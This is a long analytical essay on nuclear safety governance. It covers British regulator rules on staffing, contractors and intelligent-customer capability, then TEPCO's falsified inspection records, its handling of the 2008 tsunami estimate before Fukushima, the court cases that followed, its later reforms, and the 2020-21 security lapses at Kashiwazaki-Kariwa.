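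However, the British approach covers far more people. Condition 12 applies to the author of a safety case, the engineer who plans an outage and a contractor's welder. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) extends it to directors. Many of these people could introduce a fault that stays hidden for years, and a state examiner would struggle to write a useful test for each of their jobs.

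Simulators make the company's assessment of control-room staff more demanding than a paper review. Western European regulators expect operators to spend at least five days a year on one. Sir Frank Layfield's public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s required a simulator to be ready for training a year before the reactor started up.

Nobody has shown which country's approach produces better operators, and a fair comparison would be difficult because the reactors and the training differ. But an examination is not enough by itself, since the American crews at Three Mile Island and Peach Bottom had all passed one.

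### Job cuts and contractors

Until the 1990s, state-owned organisations ran Britain's nuclear sites and employed many of their own designers and researchers. The government then prepared parts of the industry for sale, and in 1996 it sold British Energy, which owned the newer power stations, and AEA Technology, the commercial arm of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA). Licensees cut staff and hired contractors to save money, as many other businesses were doing.

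In May 1998 a digger cut the power supply to the nuclear fuel-handling area at Dounreay, a UKAEA site on the north coast of Scotland. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, audited the site with Scotland's environment regulator and made 143 recommendations. The auditors found that reorganisation had left UKAEA short of managers and technical staff and too dependent on contractors, so it was badly placed to dismantle the site. The inspectorate audited British Energy the following year and also raised concerns about job cuts there.

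Until around 2000, a licensee had to assess the risk before modifying a cooling pump, but it could make the engineers who understood the pump redundant without a comparable assessment. The inspectorate then added condition 36 to site licences to control such changes, and a later revision also required licensees to provide enough money and people.

British licensees now accept the comparison between changing a plant and changing its organisation. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's guide *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) says the two need equal consideration. One of its examples is the 1998 explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, which killed two workers. Esso had moved key experts away from the plant without properly considering the consequences.

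Under the forum's guide, a company sorts proposed changes by their possible effect on nuclear safety and gives the riskier ones more scrutiny. A small change can still get too little scrutiny, since losing one post rarely looks dangerous. ONR warns directors and managers about "organisational drift", in which a series of changes gradually weakens the company. For large or complex reorganisations, ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) adds guidance on an overarching assessment, which makes it harder to divide one large cut into several that each look harmless.

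### The nuclear baseline

A company can assess a job cut only if it knows how many people it needs. It records this in its nuclear baseline, which lists the posts, staffing and competences required to manage nuclear safety. The baseline should include junior staff as well as managers, and headquarters staff whose work affects safety. Unless the plant is shut down, the baseline also has to cover more than the minimum crew needed to keep a shut-down plant safe.

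ONR asks licensees to allow for leave, training and sickness by using a "utilisation factor". Suppose a control-room post must be staffed around the clock, which takes 8,760 hours a year. An employee on a 37-hour week is contracted for 1,924 hours a year, so five people appear to be enough. If each is available for only 80 per cent of that time, or about 1,540 hours, the post needs six. A company that planned for five would depend on overtime from the start.

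The company then compares the people it needs with the people it has. If it is short of staff, it should have a plan to cover the shortage and a credible way of ending it, which might mean recruiting, delaying work or using contractors. It should also identify skills that only one person has and check that nobody holds conflicting roles, such as running an activity and overseeing it.

One weakness is that the licensee decides how many people it needs, and could base that number on the staff it already has. ONR tells inspectors not to accept this without evidence, but it allows a well-established company to rely on its record of good operation and safety. That record may not show that knowledge is disappearing. For example, the NRC gave Davis-Besse a good rating while acid was eating through its reactor lid.

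The safety directors' forum also warns that companies which add compliance paperwork to their normal business encourage staff to care about the appearance of compliance. It wants managers to use the baseline for ordinary decisions about recruitment and training, which would also give them a reason to keep it accurate.

### Knowledge the licensee has to keep

Some of the people on the baseline, including engineers, operators and managers, make up the company's core safety capability, the expertise it must keep in-house. Between them they must understand the safety case and make sure the company runs the plant according to it.

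ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) calls direct employment generally the most secure way to hold this knowledge, but doesn't require it. A licensee can also count staff on loan from its parent company, provided the parent cannot take them back without arrangements to preserve the capability. It can count "embedded contractors" too, who go through the licensee's training and competence checks and work much as its employees do. ONR will want to know why the licensee chose its mix of employees, loaned staff and contractors.

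The design authority is the part of the core safety capability that understands why the plant was built as it was. A plant may run for decades, and its owner will replace parts, change operating limits and lose the people who remember the original decisions. An engineer who proposes a lighter bracket may not know that the original was made heavy to survive an earthquake.

ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) expects the design authority to be independent of operations, report to the board, and be able to approve or reject design changes. If it thinks staff are running the plant unsafely, it should have formal authority to recommend suspending operations. This is weaker than a power to shut the plant down, because suspension still depends on operations managers acting on the recommendation.

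Few licensees know every component as well as its manufacturer does, so a licensee can assign the detailed knowledge of some systems to "responsible designers", often the firms that designed them, under contracts that require those firms to maintain their expertise. The licensee remains responsible for the design as a whole, and should plan for a designer going bankrupt or being bought by a competitor. A company building a new plant may at first rely heavily on the designer, but ONR expects it to take over more of the knowledge as the plant approaches operation.

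### Buying a seismic analysis

ONR defines an intelligent customer as an organisation able to "understand where and when work is needed", specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and "review, evaluate and accept" the result. A licensee most needs these abilities when it buys expertise it does not have.

Suppose a plant's safety case assumes that the strongest earthquake it must withstand would shake the ground at 0.20 g, or a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. The chance of a stronger earthquake is put at one in 10,000 a year. Geologists then publish new data about a nearby fault, and the licensee has no specialist who can recalculate the hazard. It could handle the contract as follows:

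1. **Recognise the need.** An engineer in the design authority reads the new data and sees that the old calculation may be out of date. Nobody outside the company is obliged to notice this for it.
2. **Specify the work.** The company asks for the shaking at a range of frequencies, because a tall water tank responds to slow movements that hardly affect an electrical cabinet. If it asked only for the peak acceleration, the answer would be of little use for the tank.
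3. **Set standards.** The contract requires tested software, a stated treatment of uncertainty, and analysts who meet the same competence standard as the licensee's own staff would.
4. **Supervise.** The company checks that the consultants use soil measurements from the site, and reviews their assumptions before they run the full calculation.
5. **Review and accept.** The consultants report 0.25 g. The company asks which assumption raised the figure and whether another reasonable model gives a similar one. Only then does it formally accept the report.

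The company now has to work out how shaking of 0.25 g would affect the plant. If the bolts holding down a diesel fuel tank can survive only 0.22 g, the tank needs strengthening, and the company can no longer claim in its safety case that the generators would keep running after the earthquake. The consultants may never have seen the tank. ONR lists seismic loads and the assumptions behind the design among the things a design authority should know about its plant.

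ONR says that the licensee doesn't need to know enough to do the detailed analysis itself, but must understand the limits of that analysis, challenge the contractor and be able to lead the presentation of the safety case. That is a reasonable compromise, because a plant might need a new seismic hazard study once in ten years and could not keep a good specialist busy in between.

Contracting out technical work makes it harder to keep staff who can judge it, because people usually learn to do so by doing the work themselves. An engineer who spent ten years on seismic calculations before the company contracted them out can question a consultant closely, but a successor who has only managed contracts may check only that the report has the right sections. Hiring a second consultant to review the first helps, but if the two disagree, the company still needs someone who can tell which is right.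 ONR asks for succession plans and for checks on skills that depend on one person, but a licensee still has to give its next reviewer some real analysis to do.

### What the test applies to

ONR applies the intelligent customer test to the licensee's organisation and to the work it buys. The licensee's duty to understand its own safety case comes from core safety capability, and would apply even if it employed no contractors. A company could therefore be good at buying seismic studies and still not understand how its plant would behave in an earthquake.

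Individuals carry out an organisation's intelligent customer work, and the definition used by the International Atomic Energy Agency covers both individuals and organisations. ONR lists directors and executives among those who typically have these roles, along with staff in areas such as engineering, procurement and training. Not every director has to be able to assess a seismic report. The law does not require companies to appoint intelligent customers formally, but ONR's current guide tells inspectors to look for formal appointments.

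### Flamanville and Olkiluoto

As evidence, ONR cites two reactors of the same French-German design, Flamanville 3 in France and Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, where it says decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to construction problems.

The Finnish regulator's investigators reported in 2006 that the main supplier at Olkiluoto had used subcontractors who had no nuclear experience and did not understand the quality the work required. The French utility EDF had promised its regulator that certain steam pipes at Flamanville would meet an especially high standard, but nobody told the firm that welded them. EDF later had to redo many of the welds. In 1980, the same failure had led the NRC to warn a Texas utility about "abdication of knowledge".

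Both plants opened more than ten years late, for many reasons besides their contractors. Inspections found the faulty work before either reactor ran, so it exposed the public to delay and extra cost rather than radiation. The two cases are good evidence that a customer who cannot specify and check nuclear work will get poor work, but weaker evidence for ONR's remedy, because neither plant was under British regulation.

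## TEPCO's managers and board before Fukushima, 2002 to 2011

In the 1990s British inspectors worried that licensees were losing the knowledge to judge their own plants. At TEPCO, Japan's largest utility, the first problem to come to light was instead that staff had found defects in their reactors and kept them out of the records.

### The falsified inspection records

In July 2000 the ministry that regulated nuclear power telephoned TEPCO about a 1989 inspection of a steam dryer at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* shows that the ministry and the company exchanged letters for most of the next two years. In May 2002 General Electric, which had taken part in the inspections, told TEPCO that staff might have mishandled about two dozen more cases. On 29 August 2002 TEPCO and the new regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, made 29 suspected cases public.

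Several of the cases concerned the core shroud, a steel cylinder that directs the flow of cooling water around the fuel. In 1994 staff at one reactor found cracks running almost completely around the shroud and left them out of the Japanese version of the report. TEPCO admitted that in another case it had asked for cracks to be deleted from an English report so that it would match the Japanese one. The company's investigators concluded that staff had acted improperly in 16 of the 29 cases, but that none had made a plant unsafe.

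TEPCO explained that maintenance staff had come to believe they need not report a problem that did not affect safety. They also had a practical reason to hide cracks. Japanese regulators expected a reactor to perform as designed throughout its life, so a reported crack usually meant a long shutdown, even if engineers could show that the part was still strong enough. Japan did not adopt rules for judging how much cracking a part could tolerate until 2003. The engineers may often have been right about the strength of the parts, but they had got used to deciding for themselves what to report to the regulator.

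On 2 September TEPCO (2002) announced the resignations of its chairman, Hiroshi Araki; its president, Nobuya Minami; its executive vice president in charge of nuclear power, Toshiaki Enomoto; and two senior counsellors. Tsunehisa Katsumata took over as head of the company and, as Modern Power Systems reported, said it "should start again from zero".

That October, TEPCO admitted that staff had also rigged leak tests on Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1's containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The regulator ordered the reactor shut down for a year. By 15 April 2003, all of TEPCO's reactors were offline while the company rechecked their containments.

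A further search of the records in 2007 found nearly 200 more falsifications between 1977 and 2002, according to an Associated Press report in Dawn. In 1992, staff faked the test when an emergency cooling pump failed during a government inspection at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which is evidence against the idea that they hid only harmless faults.

### Managers from outside the nuclear division

TEPCO's leaders blamed the cover-ups partly on the nuclear division's closed culture. The company's September 2002 plan, *Preventive Measures*, therefore promised to bring in outsiders. An audit department would report to the president, and its head would normally come from outside the nuclear division. Engineers would have to work elsewhere in the company before they could become nuclear managers. An ethics committee would include lawyers, academics and executives of other companies.

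In TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), a company task force reviewed the decade before the accident. It reported that between 2002 and 2010 an average of 40 per cent of new managers in the nuclear division had worked outside it, and that 207 people moved into or out of the division.

In July 2003 a capable manager from another department took charge of about 200 people in a power station's engineering department, including the staff responsible for reactor safety and for following accidents abroad. The station had no full-time senior engineer for nuclear safety, so this was one of its most important safety posts. Someone who had held the post told the task force, "I didn't think that I would be able to manage the department". The 2014 edition of the American standard would normally have ruled out such an appointment because the manager lacked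 nuclear plant experience.

A year later TEPCO cut the department to 80 people and divided its reactor safety work among other groups. Many in the nuclear division believed the company did this to make the job manageable for outsiders, although the task force found little documentary evidence for this. The task force thought the change might have left the station less able to take an overall view of reactor safety.

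The task force also doubted that the outsiders had made the division more honest. It gave more credit to a new system that recorded and published every fault. But that system handled trivial and serious faults in much the same way, and it took up a lot of the engineers' time. The internal auditors checked whether staff followed the manuals, but not whether the plant was ready for a severe accident.

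### The board in 2011

When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, Katsumata was chairman and Masataka Shimizu was president. Katsumata had risen through corporate planning and Shimizu through purchasing. The board had about 20 members, most of them career TEPCO managers. At least two had made their careers in nuclear power: Sakae Muto, the executive vice president who ran the nuclear division, and Akio Komori, a former head of Fukushima Daiichi. Ichiro Takekuro, who had run the division before Muto, had left the board in 2010 but still worked for the company.

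One or two specialists for every ten directors may be enough if the other directors question them. TEPCO conceded that the rest of the company had used the specialised nature of technical matters "as an excuse" to leave them to the nuclear division. Senior management was more demanding about output. After the 2002 scandal shut all of TEPCO's reactors and an earthquake in July 2007 stopped all seven at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, executives pressed the division to raise its capacity factor, the share of a plant's maximum output that it produces.

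In September 2008 the World Association of Nuclear Operators reviewed TEPCO's head office and said it could do more to spread a safety culture through the organisation. The company drew up seven principles, and staff chanted them as slogans at morning meetings. Each year the division reported to the president on its safety culture and found no sign of decline.

### A wave of 15.7 metres

TEPCO designed Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave from Chile in 1960. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis. Using it, TEPCO raised the design height to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, moved pumps higher and made some buildings watertight.

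The method assumed that no large tsunami would start in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, because none was on record. That July the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion contradicted this. Its experts thought a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench from northern Japan to the coast east of Tokyo. TEPCO's engineers could easily see that this would raise the estimate for Fukushima, but the company left the question to the society, which was starting work on a method based on probabilities.

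In December 2004 a tsunami off Sumatra flooded the seawater pumps of an Indian nuclear plant. In 2006, after a government study group had begun studying flooding, a trainee at TEPCO's headquarters worked out what waves of various heights would do to Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 5 and what protection would help. The task force later thought some of the trainee's suggestions were still useful, but nobody had seriously considered them at the time.

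In September 2006, new seismic guidelines required TEPCO to recheck its plants against the latest knowledge of earthquakes and tsunamis. Between March and July 2008, its staff applied a model of the earthquake that caused the great 1896 tsunami, further north, to the trench off Fukushima. The calculated wave reached 15.7 metres, but the ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level.

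According to evidence at the later criminal trial, engineers briefed Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, on the tsunami risk in June 2008. He asked about the cost and effects of a sea wall, and they estimated the cost at several tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars. On 31 July Muto decided to ask the civil engineering society to review the assumptions first. One of the engineers testified that he had not expected this decision and felt the strength go out of him.

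Takekuro learned of the estimate later. In February 2009 Katsumata and Shimizu attended a meeting on earthquake safety. Masao Yoshida, a department head who would be in charge of Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami hit in 2011, mentioned there that some people thought a wave of about 14 metres could come. Katsumata testified that Yoshida had sounded sceptical.

TEPCO did not formally commission the society's review until June 2009. In August 2010 the employee coordinating the work was worried about further delay and got the company to set up a working group on protection. The task force's chronology includes no board discussion of the 15.7-metre figure. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

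TEPCO's risk management committee considered severe accidents in February 2011, through the company's formal system for reporting its worst risks to its leaders. The nuclear division had submitted a scenario in which regulators might start to make rules about such accidents. Those rules could require expensive equipment and help residents who were suing to cancel a plant's permit. The committee accepted the scenario without discussing what would happen if an accident occurred.

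Muto's decision to ask for a second opinion before spending tens of billions of yen was reasonable. The estimate came from one calculation that assumed an earthquake nobody had recorded at that spot, and specialists disagreed about it. But TEPCO took no precautions while it waited. Making the battery rooms watertight or storing spare power supplies on higher ground would have cost far less than a wall, and would have helped whether the wave was 8 metres high or 15.

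TEPCO also made poor use of the advice it sought. It did not tell its design staff that the society's method failed to rule out a large tsunami off Fukushima. The civil engineers who estimated wave heights had no training in severe accidents, and the reactor engineers waited for them to settle on a height. Neither group had the other's knowledge, and neither was responsible for combining the two.

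### What the inquiries found

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Report*. It traced the root causes to organisational and regulatory systems rather than any individual's competence. If it was right, more knowledgeable managers in the same jobs would probably have done much the same. The finding is convincing about the regulator, which had accepted TEPCO's assurances for years, but it places little responsibility on the few people who saw the estimate and could have acted on it.

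The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations devoted a separate section of its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) to TEPCO's competence. Most of its criticism concerned the emergency. Employees had struggled to think for themselves once their procedures no longer applied, and the committee blamed TEPCO for not training them to do so.

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools the reactor without pumps. Most senior people in the plant's emergency centre assumed that it would keep working without electricity, and they believed until about midnight that it was doing so, but it had largely stopped when the tsunami hit that afternoon. The engineering team predicted from falling water-level readings that the water would drop below the top of the core at around six in the evening. The managers, who were receiving contradictory reports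 about several reactors, did not act on the prediction.

TEPCO's first report, in June 2012, was heavily criticized as self-justifying. Its task force was much more self-critical in March 2013, listing weaknesses in safety awareness, technical capability and the ability to discuss risk with outsiders. The company had relied so heavily on manufacturers and contractors that its own engineers lost skill. It had feared that admitting any need for better protection would lead to lawsuits, demands from local residents and long shutdowns. The task force wrote that every executive in charge of nuclear power had regarded safety as the top priority, but they thought the company had already achieved it.

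TEPCO stood to gain from this candour because it wanted to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and had to convince a new regulator that it had changed. Even so, it conceded that better preparation might have prevented the accident, which was awkward for the former executives it was supporting in court.

### The criminal and shareholder cases

Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' review panel overruled them, and in 2016 court-appointed lawyers charged Katsumata, Muto and Takekuro with professional negligence causing death and injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. It found that they could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty to have a duty to shut the plant down, partly because it doubted that the 2002 government assessment was reliable. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023, as The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty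 verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* reported. Katsumata died in 2024. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final, ending the only criminal trial over the accident, according to TerraDaily.

The shareholders' case went differently at first. Japanese law lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf if the company won't, and any damages go to the company. A group of TEPCO shareholders sued Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro, Muto and Komori this way in March 2012. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered the first four to pay about 13.3 trillion yen (some 95 billion dollars) to cover dismantling the reactors, compensating residents and cleaning up contamination. It found Komori not liable (Fortune, 2022). He had joined the board only in 2010, too late for protective work to be finished before the accident.

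Judge Yoshihide Asakura said the executives "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility", according to Yamaguchi (2022), *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*. The court considered the government assessment credible enough to require action. It thought the executives should have ordered the main buildings and key equipment rooms to be made watertight while they waited for the society's review, and that this could have prevented the disaster.

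On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment and dismissed the shareholders' own appeal for 22 trillion yen. It held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled as of October 2026.

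In both cases, the judges who cleared the executives mainly considered whether the 2002 assessment was strong enough evidence to create a legal duty. They did not find that the executives had managed the plant well. A manager may be foolish not to take a cheap precaution against a risk, even when the law does not require it.

Judges also could not be sure that a precaution would have worked. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court cleared the state of liability, partly because a sea wall built to match the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which was much larger and came from a different direction. This argument applies less to watertight rooms and backup power, which do not depend on predicting the wave correctly.

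### Would better-qualified managers have acted?

Katsumata and Shimizu had no background in reactors, and a course in nuclear safety might have led them to question Yoshida further in February 2009. But Muto had made the important decision seven months earlier. He had a nuclear engineering degree and had spent his career in the field, so he would probably have met any qualification standard for his post. Takekuro, another career nuclear manager, did not reverse the decision.

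The engineers raised the tsunami risk in a series of briefings in 2008. They calculated the height of the wave, took the result to the right executive and estimated the cost of a seawall. After he made his decision, they accepted it for two years. They could have pressed harder, but TEPCO gave them no obvious place to do so. The quality auditors reviewed manuals, and no independent safety office reported to the board.

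TEPCO's incentives explain more. The company spent tens of billions of yen on cracked shrouds because the cracks could stop a reactor, even though the task force said this work did not improve safety. A watertight battery room would not have increased output. Asking for one also meant admitting that a large tsunami was possible, and managers expected residents and regulators to demand a shutdown in response.

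Incentives did not make inaction inevitable, though. Another utility, the owner of the Tokai Daini plant further down the coast, had the same regulator and much the same reasons to avoid expense. It still began raising the wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was unfinished in March 2011, but two of the plant's three emergency generators kept running. One difference is that the prefecture's estimate was public, while TEPCO did not publish its own.

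Expertise would have mattered most in identifying cheaper options than a wall. Muto and his staff discussed whether a 15.7-metre wave was likely and what a wall would cost. A chairman who knew little about tsunamis could still have asked what would happen to the reactors if the estimate was right, which the trainee had begun to work out for Unit 5 in 2006.

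## TEPCO's reforms and Japan's test of an operator's fitness, 2012 to 2026

TEPCO's nuclear managers had known enough about the tsunami risk to act on it but had put off doing so. From 2012 the company tried to train its executives to behave differently and to surround them with people who would challenge them. It also had to persuade a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), that it was fit to run a reactor.

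### Outsiders on the board and around it

TEPCO could not pay for the accident alone. In July 2012 the government invested a trillion yen and took control of the company, and outside directors became a majority of its board.

That September TEPCO set up the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee, five Japanese and foreign experts who advised the board and monitored the task force led by the company's president. According to World Nuclear News' *Advisory group sees progress at Fukushima Daiichi*, its chairman was Dale Klein, a former head of the US NRC, and his deputy was Lady Barbara Judge, a former chair of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Another member, Masafumi Sakurai, was a former prosecutor who had sat on the Diet's inquiry into the accident.

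The committee had trouble at first. Klein said in December 2012 that it had been hard to get accurate information from TEPCO and that the company still underestimated how difficult it would be to change (Claims Journal, 2012).

### The six measures

The task force published its Nuclear Safety Reform Plan in March 2013. It concluded that the reforms after the 2002 scandal had failed because the nuclear division's leaders had treated misconduct as a problem of middle managers and plant staff, and had made no plan to change themselves. TEPCO therefore began its new reforms with its top leaders.

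Under the first measure, executives would study the accident, the principles of reactor design, and how other companies handled risk. TEPCO modelled the training on American courses, including Emory University's course for outside directors. "Nuclear leaders", meaning site superintendents, the division's general managers and everyone above them, also had to meet five "behavioural indicators". These included facing natural hazards with humility and telling the public honestly about remaining risks. The company would review these leaders every quarter, partly by asking their superiors, colleagues, subordinates, contractors and local residents.

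Candidates for these posts had to know the practical work of a power station and have served as a chief reactor engineer, as a "risk communicator" or in the new oversight office. They would train on an operators' simulator, study how severe accidents develop, and walk through the plant to learn its layout. Someone who meets these requirements should at least know where the battery rooms are and what happens if they flood. The behavioural indicators are much harder to apply, because colleagues cannot easily tell whether a manager is humble about tsunami risk until they see how the manager responds to a warning.

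The second measure created a Nuclear Safety Oversight Office that reported to the board. TEPCO planned a staff of about 20, a quarter of them from outside the company, with roughly two at each plant. They could see any information and attend any meeting on nuclear safety, and their duties included monitoring the president's attention to safety. TEPCO's *Establishment of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office* (2013) named John Crofts, a former safety director at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the office's head. An engineer who disagreed with a decision like Muto's in 2008 could now take the objection to the office.

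Under the same measure, the plan expected middle managers to speak up if a leader played down safety. The task force cited as an example managers at another company who had argued for four years before they got money for earthquake protection. TEPCO would assess its own middle managers on the five indicators too, and give them credit for tackling difficult problems as well as for results.

The remaining measures were more technical:

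- **Measure 3** encouraged staff to propose safety improvements, in competitions held about twice a year. It also told engineers to take affordable precautions against extreme hazards before they had finished calculating how likely those hazards were.
- **Measure 4** created specialist posts for explaining risks to the public and the regulator.
- **Measure 5** gave emergencies a single chain of command, modelled on the American Incident Command System.
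- **Measure 6** trained TEPCO's own employees to do emergency repairs for the first 72 hours without contractors.

Measure 3 relates most directly to the 2008 tsunami decision. TEPCO reports that it received 1,400 proposals between fiscal 2013 and 2020 and accepted 88.

### What Japanese law asks of technical staff

Under Japan's Reactor Regulation Act, an operator must have the technical ability to build a reactor and run it properly. Regulators judge this with a 2004 guideline that covers the operator's organisation, supply of engineers, experience, quality assurance, training, and appointment of qualified people to key posts. TEPCO's February 2017 submission followed these headings, which do not cover the board or the president.

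The law also requires a chief reactor engineer, who supervises operational safety and must have passed a state examination. Until 2007 a senior manager at the plant usually held this post alongside another job. After a data falsification scandal, the government ordered TEPCO to make the post full-time and to let the engineer report directly to the president instead of through the site superintendent. That made the engineers more independent but less influential. They had no staff or budget, and each now covered two to four reactors instead of one or two. Fewer employees sat the examination. The 2013 plan tried to restore the post's standing by reserving it for people of senior rank and linking it to the oversight office. TEPCO later counted 33 successful candidates between fiscal 2011 and 2018, most of them at the end of that period.

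### How TEPCO measured its progress

TEPCO reported on the reforms every quarter, using numerical indicators from early 2015, and assessed itself against ten traits of a healthy safety culture. In its January 2017 self-assessment, it wrote that the priority of nuclear safety had "permeated throughout the organization" thanks to conversations, emails and morning meetings. Emails and meetings are easy to count, but they show only that leaders sent the message, not that staff acted on it.

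The monitoring committee reviewed that assessment and found significant progress but recommended further improvements (World Nuclear News, *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment*). Klein had already said in 2015, after visiting the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, that it was physically much safer than before (The Japan Times, 2015). In June 2017 he said that TEPCO's safety culture had "taken great strides and is taking hold", a comment TEPCO published.

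The committee criticised TEPCO most sharply over its lack of openness. Klein complained that the lack of an effective communication programme undid much of the staff's hard work, according to NucNet. The NRA rated how well utilities shared information with it during accident drills in fiscal 2017, and gave Kashiwazaki-Kariwa the lowest of three grades (The Japan Times (2018)). TEPCO also sent out a mistaken report after an earthquake in June 2019. At a later press conference, Klein said the committee wanted to know whether TEPCO could recognise problems without outsiders pointing them out, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body.

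### Was TEPCO fit to run a reactor?

In September 2013 TEPCO applied to restart units 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the Sea of Japan coast. The NRA normally checks an operator's technical ability against the 2004 guideline. Because TEPCO had caused the accident, the commissioners also asked whether the company was fit to operate reactors. They had no established test for this.

In 2017 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) put seven principles to TEPCO's management, asked for a response to each, and questioned the executives in person. That September it postponed its expected approval after critics said it had not discussed the company's fitness enough. An editorial in The Japan Times (2017) called the way the NRA was concluding its review "less than convincing".

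The NRA granted permission on 27 December 2017. It saw no reason to conclude that TEPCO lacked the technical ability to install and properly run reactors, a finding it later quoted in *東京電力ホールディングス株式会社の原子炉設置者としての適格性に係る判断（平成29年12月27日）の再確認結果* (2023). This is weaker than finding that the company was fit. The finding rested heavily on what executives had said in meetings, and the commissioners seem to have known this, because they refused to rely on the executives' promises alone.

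They required TEPCO to write its promises into the plant's operational safety programme. The NRA approves this document, the law obliges the operator to follow it, and inspectors can check whether it does. In the form JAIF reported in 2023, the promises are to:

- finish dismantling Fukushima Daiichi
- invest the resources that safety requires
- hold the president responsible
- put safety first in running the plants
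- reduce risks
- share information with local people
- keep improving voluntarily.

An inspector can confirm that TEPCO has paid for a pump much more easily than that a company has broken a promise to put safety first, at least until something goes wrong. The NRC's 1985 conditions for Three Mile Island were easier to check, since anyone could see whether the plant's operator still had its outside directors and their safety committee.

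### The borrowed card and the broken detectors

On 20 September 2020 a control-room operator at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa couldn't find his identity card. He took a colleague's card from an unlocked locker, lied about who he was at several gates, had the system register his own biometric data under the colleague's name, and entered the main control room. Guards noticed that he didn't look like the photograph but let him through. TEPCO's *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021) explains that some contract guards were reluctant to confront TEPCO employees, who had complained about them in the past.

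TEPCO told the NRA the next day. The NRA nevertheless approved the plant's safety programme, which included the seven promises, at the end of October. NRA staff had been slow to tell the commissioners about the incident, and commissioner Shinsuke Yamanaka later acknowledged that staff and commissioners had not always shared information properly.

A worse failure came to light in January 2021. Intrusion detectors around the site had been breaking down, and staff had left some unrepaired. The NRA later said some equipment had been out of service for about 11 months without an effective substitute. In March it gave the case a "red" rating, the most serious on its scale.

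The causes went back years. TEPCO had leased the equipment from a security company, Japan Nuclear Security System, which used some of the lease income to pay for maintenance. To save money, TEPCO cut its annual lease payments from about 1.34 billion yen in fiscal 2015 to 130 million in 2020, and also reduced the maintenance contract. The contractor warned both the plant and the head of TEPCO's nuclear division that quality would suffer. Headquarters told the contractor to talk to the plant. The contractor then cut its local team from six people to three and sent its first-response engineers from Tokyo. Plant staff began waiting for several detectors to fail before ordering repairs.

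The group that managed security thought this was acceptable because guards could watch the gaps on cameras. Some guards doubted that they could follow so many screens, but the group didn't listen. Colleagues from other TEPCO plants had questioned the slow repairs in fiscal 2015, and internal auditors had noted them in 2017 without pressing for faster ones. The plant tracked its security culture by counting lost passes, unlocked cars, and people who displayed their cards in places such as the cafeteria.

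### Why years of reform did not prevent it

TEPCO traced both cases to a poor understanding of security risks, managers' ignorance of conditions on site, and a failure to correct problems that others had pointed out. It concluded that nothing in the reports to the president would have alerted him, but that the head of the nuclear division could have prevented the detector failures by following up the contractor's warning. TEPCO had put the head of that division in overall charge of the investigation, although a committee under Toshihiko Itami, a former senior prosecutor, checked its findings and interviewed 29 people, including the president.

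The reforms may have contributed to the scandal. TEPCO admitted that managers had concentrated on areas where problems were already visible, such as emergency equipment and drills. The 2013 plan had also defined the oversight office's work in terms of reactor safety, and TEPCO did not ask the office to examine security culture as well until after the scandal.

Richard Meserve, another former NRC chairman, advised the NRA on the case. *NRA comments on advisors' advice/comments received for two issues* (Fuketa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) records that he rejected the excuse that managers lack the knowledge to oversee security. He had found security questions easier to master than many reactor safety questions. Toyoshi Fuketa, the NRA's chairman, agreed, and wondered whether Japanese executives had been following an ideal in which the boss leaves the details to subordinates and steps in only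 to take the blame. Fuketa also thought that treating security as a special, secret subject had protected people who were not good at it.

Fuketa's explanation fits the evidence better than a lack of training does. Managers didn't need technical knowledge to ask how many detectors were broken, but the site's senior managers seldom visited the security headquarters, where they would have found out. TEPCO's leaders had handled the tsunami estimate in much the same way.

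Some evidence favours TEPCO. Its two Fukushima plants, under the same head office and reform plan, repaired their detectors promptly. They had newer equipment and more technicians, so local decisions about contracts explain much of the difference from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. TEPCO also did invest in backup power, venting and emergency crews, and nothing in the security cases suggests that these would have failed. But repair delays at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had begun in fiscal 2016, the year before Klein said the new culture was taking hold, and executive training and an oversight office had not brought them to the board's attention.

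### The ban, the second review and the restart

On 23 March 2021 the NRA moved the plant from category 1 of its inspection scale, for operators that can correct their own problems, to category 4, for a prolonged or serious decline in safety work. On 14 April it forbade TEPCO to move nuclear fuel there until the plant had returned to category 1. Because a reactor cannot run without fuel, the order blocked the restart that the company's finances depended on.

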